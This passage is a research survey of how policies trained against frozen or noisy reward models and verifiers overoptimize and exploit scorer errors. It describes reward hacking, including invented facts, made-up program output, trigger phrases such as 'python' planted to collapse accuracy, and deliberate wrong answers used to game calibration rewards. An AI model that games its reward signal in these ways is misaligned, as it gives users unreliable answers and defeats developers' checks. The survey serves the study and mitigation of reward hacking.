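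These worst-case theorems show that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how many failures in practice have this cause.

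## Experiments with policies trained against frozen reward models

To find out how often a frozen scorer misleads a policy in practice, researchers need a measure of quality that the training does not use. Some train policies on video games, where the game's own score is the true reward, and others use a second reward model in place of human judgment. They usually look for overoptimization, in which the frozen scorer's score keeps rising after the other measure has begun to fall.

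### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies on Atari games and simulated robots, using a reward model that learned from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Normally they collected comparisons throughout training and kept updating the reward model. In one variant they collected comparisons only at the beginning, when the policy was still performing badly. For this test, a program supplied about 5,500 comparisons per game and 700 per robot task. It always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so labeling mistakes can't explain the results.

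The policies trained on early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few won. The experiment shows that early data were insufficient, but it can't separate the effect of freezing the reward model from that of poor data.

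Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze much better reward models in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They first trained policies and reward models together on nine Atari games, using up to 6,800 comparisons per run, of which 6,300 came from clips recorded during training. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new policy against it from scratch for 50 million steps. The frozen model's training data therefore covered every stage of a successful run.

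The new policy did not score significantly better in any of the nine games than policies trained alongside a changing reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. Yet Ibarz and colleagues had found that predicted and true rewards agreed reasonably well in most games on the successful policies' play. A reward model's predictions could therefore match the true reward on one policy's play but not on another's, even in the same game.

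The three games that collapsed are the same three the team added because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. A new policy may therefore find a flaw in the reward model before it finds the real points, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Policies sometimes also exploited errors in reward models that were updated during training. Their game scores dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. These drops were temporary because new comparisons soon covered the bad behavior. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models.

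A frozen reward model did better in most of the tasks in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. The researchers used four small grid games, three of them from earlier studies, and modified versions of three standard robot simulations. In every task, the reward the policy receives has a deliberate flaw. In one game, for example, the policy should push a box upward but can earn more by repeatedly pressing a button that moves the box down. The researchers trained a reward model on data with little or no trace of the flaw, froze it, and trained policies on its predictions, with ten runs per task.

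In five of the seven tasks, these policies did as well as policies trained on the true reward, partly because the reward model was frozen. If the model had kept learning from the flawed reward, it would have learned to reward the button, and the policy would have learned to press it.

The other two tasks failed for different reasons:

- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a cell that the policy should always avoid, but the flawed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the reward model's training data and absent half the time afterwards. Nine of the ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. The policies earned little of the flawed reward either, so the frozen model's own errors had misled them.
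- In Tomato Watering, stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward rose well above what real watering could earn, while the amount of real watering fell. A reward model that receives only the altered picture can't detect the difference.

The experiment with a simulated four-legged robot counted as one of the five successes, but one of its ten runs failed. In that run, the predicted reward climbed far above anything achievable and the true performance collapsed. The other nine runs kept the average close to normal. A developer who trains a single policy could get either result from the same frozen model.

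### Checking one preference model with another

Conversations have no game score, so Bai and colleagues used a second preference model to check the first. They split their comparison data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other only to evaluate the policy's responses. If the policy learns to exploit quirks of the first model, its responses should score lower on the second.

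The two models agreed closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher average scores than the other model did. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with their seven model sizes and found larger preference models harder to exploit. Policies trained on small preference models eventually received low scores from the largest one.

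The gap between two such models probably understates the problem. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and covered the same kinds of response, so both models could overrate the same bad answer. Bai and colleagues gave this as a reason not to treat the experiments as conclusive.

Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The policy improved a good deal, but less than its preference-model scores predicted. It may have exploited the preference model, but the conversations also differed. The predictions came from single replies that the policy added to existing conversations, whereas in the human test the competing policies had also written all the earlier replies. When the researchers scored the conversations from the human test with the same preference model, a significant part of the gap disappeared.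 A developer could easily mistake that part, which came from the change in conversations, for overoptimization.

An earlier policy in the same project was a clearer case, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Its scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers but in the middle on ordinary requests, a difference that a single average score would have hidden. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

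### Scaling laws for overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can train before its true reward starts to fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labelers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each frozen proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

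Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly that gain erodes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table applies the formulas to invented values of α and β.

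| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

A small reduction in β therefore lets the policy train much further before its gold reward falls. In the experiments, β decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every proxy size, so β accounted for the whole advantage of a larger proxy.

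Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They selected it because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, which is the only score a developer sees during an ordinary run.

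They also varied the amount of data and the size of the policy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Using four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times did not.

A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The more capable policy therefore did not seem to exploit more of the proxy's errors, though this comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a scorer, which the policies they tested were not.

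The gold model makes these measurements practical, but because it defines the true reward, the experiment can't detect cases where the gold model disagrees with people. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so their mistakes may have been more alike than those of a person and a reward model would be.

#### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

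gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest. A policy therefore can't expect to gain more than the best of those responses that fit the prompt would give it, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1, the most favorable case, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37%.

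The formula also suggests how far to optimize. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the limit stays constant as the KL divergence grows, but the proxy's errors have more influence. A real policy can still get worse past that point, because the proof doesn't rule out performance far below the limit.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results support slow growth well, but they are weaker evidence for the exact form. With noise-free labels, the results for the two larger proxies did favor √(log M).

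Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and also reweighted sampled responses according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but they did not train any policies. In earlier experiments, trained policies fell short of that optimum, so the law still needs to be tested with policy training.

#### Results with current models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies using three families of language model, two gold models and proxies matched for accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the increase in proxy score had no corresponding increase in gold reward. The gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing.

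Policies trained on equally accurate proxies learned different faults, so a proxy's accuracy did not indicate which fault a policy would learn. One proxy scored confident, specific statements too highly, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another scored displays of diligence too highly, and policies trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Neither proxy checked whether answers were factually correct.

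The rise and fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues described also occurs when a judge scores responses against rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on medical questions and tested them on a different, harder set. The gold score rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 points by step 600. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

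Looking for a falling gold score would not have revealed the wrong-drawer failure that Luo and colleagues found, because overall success rose.

### Whether a KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty leads to a better policy or just a less changed one. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy of the same size, varying the strength of the penalty. Policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy earned the same gold reward, however strong the penalty was, and also when there was none.

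The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, making the policy settle sooner. It also raised the proxy score at each KL divergence without raising the gold reward, which made the proxy score more misleading. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments for this reason. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Early stopping is still useful if training would otherwise continue past the peak. But a developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know where the peak is, and has to choose both the stopping point and λ without that measurement.

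Bai and colleagues used a KL penalty so weak that it probably had little effect. Their λ was 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. On their preference model's scale, people have a 52% chance of preferring a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

A policy can also get worse while its KL divergence stays small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the logged KL divergence rose from 0.001 to 0.007 and accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, 141 answers on a set of 320 questions had changed from right to wrong, and 4 had changed from wrong to right. The responses had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

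These KL values may be larger than they look, because GRPO software often logs the average per token. If these are per-token averages, 0.007 would amount to 3.5 over a 500-token response, which is in the range where Gao and colleagues saw substantial changes under best-of-n.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning* tests whether any penalty strength, λ, could work. For each of its four grid games, the researchers compared a cautious reference policy, a policy that exploited the flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. They then looked for a λ at which the policy trained on the true reward would score highest on reward minus penalty. With a KL penalty, no such λ existed in any of ten runs of Tomato Watering or of Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch inflates the reward for collecting rocks. In the other two games, the share of runs with a suitable λ ranged from 0% to 100%, depending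 on the game and on how random the policies' actions were.

The calculation shows that the penalty never favors the good policy if that policy has to move as far from the reference as the exploitative one and earns less of the flawed reward. In that case, a penalty strong enough to prevent the exploitation also prevents the improvement. Unlike language-model training, the test used the flawed reward directly instead of a learned scorer, and it measured divergence between the situations and actions that the policies produced, not between probabilities of responses.

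These results suggest that a KL penalty mainly limits how far training goes, and that it improves the final policy only when exploiting the scorer requires changing the policy more than doing the task well does.

### When the score doesn't rise

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, found that real performance can collapse even when the predicted score does not rise. They studied world models, learned simulators that predict both the next situation and the reward. A frozen world model therefore supplies the policy's experience as well as its scores.

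For each of two tasks, robot running and robot walking, they trained 45 policies in the real environment (itself a physics simulation) and trained a world model on 500,000 recorded steps. The world model ranked the policies well, with a rank correlation to their real returns of 0.96 for running and 0.80 for walking, where 1 means the same order.

They then gave ten policies per task 500 more updates against the frozen world model:

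| Task | Average change in real return | Average change in predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Running | −22.4 | −4.6 |
| Walking | −28.5 | −17.5 |

One running policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its predicted return moved only from 371.6 to 372.9. A developer monitoring only the predictions would have missed the drop. Tests with two or four real episodes also failed to detect the cases where the world model misranked the old and new versions of a policy.

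The updates were meant to raise the predicted return but on average did not, so the policies had not simply learned to exploit the world model. The extra training may have damaged them. Giving the same policies 500 updates in the real environment would show how much of the loss came from the frozen world model. The experiment does show that a steady score does not prove a policy is still good, even when the model producing the score had ranked earlier policies almost perfectly.

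### Whether freezing is the cause

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout training instead of only beforehand. The Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues are the best evidence for this. Their frozen reward models started with more data than those updated during training had for most of a run, yet they produced far worse policies in three games. Once the policy began to exploit a reward model, fresh comparisons could correct the model only if it was still being updated.

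The reward models already had these errors when the researchers froze them. Freezing made the errors permanent, which matters only if a policy can find and exploit them. Ibarz and colleagues reported no comparable collapse in the other six Atari games, and frozen models matched the true reward in five of the seven tasks with deliberate flaws. The judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor used for mathematics also stayed fairly well calibrated through its main run.

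Updating a reward model helps only if the new labels are better than its current scores. In the Atari experiments, the new labels came from the true game score. In the game with the misleading button, they would have come from the flawed reward, so freezing the reward model protected the policy. Labels from people who prefer fluent but false answers would cause the same problem as the flawed reward.

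The length of training also matters. Bai and colleagues saw close agreement for the first 150,000 samples, and *Rubric Dropout* reports real improvement for about 240 steps. If either experiment had stopped there, its frozen scorer would have looked harmless. The mathematics run lasted 100 steps, so its good result does not show that the same judge would stay reliable for 1,000.

These experiments also don't show how often frozen scorers fail in ordinary development. The seven grid and robot tasks all contained deliberate flaws, and Ibarz and colleagues chose three of the nine games because they were difficult. The failure rates of two in seven tasks and three in nine games therefore can't be used to estimate the risk for a new language model.

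## Random errors and errors the policy can learn to trigger

The harm a frozen scorer does depends less on how many mistakes it makes than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. The policy can't make random mistakes more likely, so they usually slow training without changing its direction. But if the scorer accepts bad responses that share some feature, such as a stock phrase, the policy can learn to write the phrase instead of doing the task.

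### False positives, false negatives and J

The simplest scorer gives each response a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject). It can make two kinds of error: accepting a bad response (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad responses it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of good responses it rejects.

Scorers differ widely in both rates. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares scorers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A checker with fixed rules had an FNR of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had an FNR of 16.2% and an FPR of 33.6%.

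Suppose the errors are random: every bad response has the same chance of being accepted, and every good one the same chance of being rejected. If a share g of the policy's responses to a prompt are good, the average score is

g(1 − FNR) + (1 − g)FPR = FPR + J × g, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Subtracting this average from the expected score of each kind of response gives their average advantages:

good response: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J × g) = J(1 − g)

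bad response: FPR − (FPR + J × g) = −J × g

A perfect scorer has J = 1, so random errors multiply the average advantages by J. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the language-model verifier. The table shows four invented scorers on a prompt where half the responses are good.

| FPR | FNR | J | Average advantage of a good response | Average advantage of a bad response |
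|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | −0.2 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

When J is zero, the scorer accepts good and bad responses equally often, so training favors neither. When J is negative, it accepts bad responses more often than good ones, so training makes the policy worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the effect over a whole run. In their simplest model, the policy has one good and one bad way to answer a prompt. Under GRPO, the share of bad responses, p, changes at the rate

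dp/dt = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the scores. Every factor except J is positive, so p shrinks toward zero if J is positive and grows toward one if J is negative. Random errors then affect how long training takes but not where it ends, as long as J stays above zero. At J = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while randomly flipping the test results, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of J.

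The delay can be much longer late in training. If the scorer never rejects a good response, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If it rejects some good responses, p falls only in proportion to 1/t, so cutting the share of bad responses to a hundredth takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times. This happens because GRPO divides by s, and wrongly rejected responses keep the scores spread out even when nearly every response is good.

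Real runs stop after a limited number of steps, so slower learning usually means a worse policy. Gupta and Joshi report that the programming model scored 20.8 with correct test results. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Based on the formula, one reason may be that frequent false positives spread the scores out more than frequent false negatives do while most responses are bad, so dividing by s weakens the signal more.

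### How much random error a policy tolerates

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. On randomly chosen questions, they reversed the scores of all four responses, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With scores reversed on 40% of questions, J is only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the scores were correct. With scores reversed on 50% of questions, J is zero, and training failed.

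A signal one-fifth as strong should need about five times as many steps, but accuracy leveled off within 150. Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that much of the improvement required little information about correctness. They rewarded the same model only for using 40 stock phrases common in step-by-step reasoning, and its accuracy peaked at 70.2%. Accuracy later fell because the policy kept revisiting finished solutions until it ran out of space for an answer.

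The improvement may also look larger than it is because it starts from 5%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning, so some of the rise from 5% may reflect the model learning to present answers in the expected form.

Qwen models may also have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which tested this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model trained further on mathematics, reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Mirage or Method?* argues that memorized test problems are not the whole explanation, because models also tolerated poor rewards on other tasks they were already good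 at.

Weaker models tolerate fewer reversed rewards. When Lv and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with rewards reversed for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Qwen-2.5-3B still learned with 40% reversed, but more slowly than the larger Qwen model. The formula for J does not include the policy's initial ability, so it can't predict these differences.

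Lv and colleagues also trained policies on open-ended requests, using learned reward models that agreed with people on 85%, 75% or 65% of test labels. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% and the one trained with the 65% model by a net 25%. The least accurate model's scores also varied the least, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its errors from that of low reward variance.

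#### Errors that cluster

The derivation of J assumes that errors on different responses are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this assumption for rule-based verifiers on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight answers with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. One cause may be that answers to the same problem share a format the checker handles badly, such as a fraction. Differences in difficulty between problems also produce clustering, and Xin does not separate the two causes.

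Clustering does not have a consistent effect on training. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, reversed the scores of whole groups up to 15% of the time and stayed within 2 points of the best result with correct scores. Reversing the scores of 10% of individual responses lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. J is 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so it wrongly predicts that the second would do less harm.

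A mistake in the answer key affects every response to a question in the same way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied this by replacing correct answers with the policy's own most common wrong ones. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every answer in the key was wrong, whereas Llama models learned to give the wrong answers and did worse on new problems.

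Other evidence suggests that accuracy falls more steadily as the share of wrong answers grows. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhu and Kang (2026), who found in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that wrong keys of this kind lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. But 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such key turned out to be right. The result for Qwen may have the same weakness, since an automatic checker decided which answers counted as wrong.

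### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a perfect checker to see which ones a policy would exploit. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each problem, and then tested them on 500 new problems:

| Planted error | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
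|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of marking formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
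| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The policies learned to avoid the false negatives tied to formatting, so these errors did very little harm. The false positives in the last three rows did far more. With the 10% tolerance, the FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then scored 1, so all the advantages were close to zero and accuracy stopped improving.

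The two planted words had different effects because the policies used them in different kinds of answers. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word at the start of an ordinary solution. Those rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up its output, since they could not run it. This kind of collapse can start from a very low false positive rate.

#### Frequency and conditional advantage

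To find out which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues ran 51 more experiments with OLMo3-7B, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before training, they measured how often the policy used the phrase and the phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker. Suppose half of all responses are right, so that a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1 after division by the standard deviation. If 60% of the responses with the phrase are right, its conditional advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

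These four phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Ignored |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Plateau |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Plateau |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Collapse |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because training reinforced a way of answering that was usually wrong. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the instructions and never answered. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with right answers, even when they were rare at first, and accuracy leveled off.

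A calculation suggests why the policy ignored rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage. The scorer gives a 1 both to responses containing the phrase and to right answers without it, so whichever is more common gets more total reinforcement. If 5% of responses contain the phrase and 20% of the rest are right, right answers without the phrase make up 19% of all responses, nearly four times the phrase's share. Those right answers can therefore spread first, and as the average score approaches 1, the phrase's advantage shrinks toward zero.

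All 51 phrases started with frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the experiment does not cover triggers that are much rarer. It also used one model and one task, but the main contrast between delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

#### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Making an error less reliable can stop a policy from exploiting it. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept only half of the wrong answers containing "python", training went almost as well as with no errors. Wrong answers containing the word scored 0.5 on average, while right answers scored 1. With 80% acceptance, the Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. Right answers still scored slightly higher on average, an advantage they lose when the checker accepts every wrong answer containing the word.

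A checker that makes fewer errors can also do more harm. The checker that accepted answers close to the right one allowed errors both above and below it. When the researchers changed it to accept errors on only one side, the initial FPR fell, but the final policies were worse, especially with OLMo. A one-sided tolerance may train the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

The starting policy matters too. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during the run, so the planted error had no effect.

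False negatives are usually easier to escape. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, so the initial false negative rate was close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo repeated English words in a way that fooled the language detector. If the checker had instead rejected every answer to some kind of question, regardless of the answer's form, neither policy could have escaped the false negatives or learned anything from training on those questions.

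### The same pattern in ordinary scorers

Researchers planted the errors above. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, including many errors that occurred naturally, and similarly concluded that whether the policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

Some language-model judges accept answers with no content, and policies trained against them have learned to write almost only such answers. Process reward models, which score individual steps, have also failed. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used one to score whole solutions, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

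Other false positives inflate the score without changing the policy much. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) in which programming tests let some faulty programs pass. The training reward was 8.37 points higher than with better tests, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy had apparently not learned to produce them.

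A policy may need many steps to find an error. Gupta and Joshi report that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges eight biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. The reliance on Qwen matters because Qwen models tolerate random errors unusually well. They may also exploit scorers more readily. In one comparison of models that had already seen examples of cheating, Qwen models began to cheat, while Llama-3.1-8B mostly did not.

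These results also limit when mathematical corrections for known error rates work. The corrections assume that the rates stay the same, but the rate of an exploitable error rises as the policy learns to trigger it.

### Reward models that favor stated confidence

A policy can add confident wording to any answer, right or wrong, so it can learn to exploit a scorer that favors such wording. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They made two copies of each response from RewardBench and added a line stating confidence on a scale of 0 to 10, with a score of 7 to 10 in one copy and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the response was the worse one in its original RewardBench pair.

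Leng and colleagues also asked language models for their confidence before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the models gave a wide range of confidence ratings before training and mostly high ones afterwards. This happened with both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The shift toward high confidence may therefore come from the preference data rather than from anything specific to reward models.

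They then trained policies with and without two corrections. The table gives results for Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA without written reasoning. ECE and AUROC here describe the policy's stated confidence, not the scorer's output.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.59 | 72% |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76% |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.51 | 77% |
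| The same, with a corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77% |
| The same, with corrected scores (PPO-C) | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77% |

The reward model's bias mattered most when training gave the policy regular chances to exploit it. Ordinary PPO lowered the policy's calibration error (ECE) in 9 of 12 comparisons across six datasets and two ways of answering. But its training prompts had not asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model rarely scored one. When the researchers added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, ECE ended above its starting value in 9 of 12 comparisons.

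#### Two corrections

The first correction, PPO-M, changes the reward model and needs no new human labels. Leng and colleagues turned each preference pair into four responses by combining both the better and the worse response with high and low confidence. They then trained the reward model further to score the better response higher when it came with high confidence and the worse response higher when it came with low confidence.

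The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. A program removes the confidence rating from the response, obtains the score r, and computes

adjusted score = r + 2(r − r̄)(c − 0.5)

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If r̄ is 1, the adjustment works like this:

| Score without the rating | Adjusted score, c = 0.9 | Adjusted score, c = 0.1 |
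|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (above average) | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 (below average) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

High confidence now raises the reward only when the response scores above average. Both corrections usually reduced ECE without changing accuracy much, and the policies did about as well as ordinary PPO policies on tests of general conversation.

However, neither correction trains the policy to state its actual chance of being right. The PPO-C formula is linear in c, so the best rating is always 1 for a response with an above-average expected score and 0 for one with a below-average expected score. The formula also compares scores across prompts, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can make an answer count as above average.

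AUROC stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 in the table above, so stated confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right. On grade-school mathematics without written reasoning, the policy trained with PPO-C was right 10% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.80.

### Correctness rewards and the Brier term

Replacing the reward model with a perfect answer key does not fix overconfidence. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the reward does not depend on the confidence the policy states. Language models commonly start out overconfident, and this reward does not train them to be less so.

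Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compare rewards that also depend on the stated confidence, c. One of these, which they credit to Damani and colleagues (2026), subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward:

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

If the policy has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of c, its expected reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². This is highest when c = p, where it equals p². The policy therefore does best by stating its true probability of being right, and increasing that probability always raises its expected reward.

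The balance between the two terms matters. Suppose the policy has a 25% chance of answering a hard question correctly. It could try and state a confidence of 25%, or it could give a deliberately wrong answer and state a confidence of zero:

| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.25 | 0 |
| Negative Brier score only | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.06 | 0 |
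| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.13 | 0 |

With the Brier score alone, or with too much weight on it, a policy earns more by giving up than by trying. On real datasets, Tan and colleagues found that policies sometimes learn to give up, and that rewards designed to prevent this did so. They also ordered several reward formulas by whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more, with correctness alone at the overconfident end and the Brier combination near the middle. In experiments on mathematics and on questions about supplied documents, the policies' stated confidence tended to follow this order.

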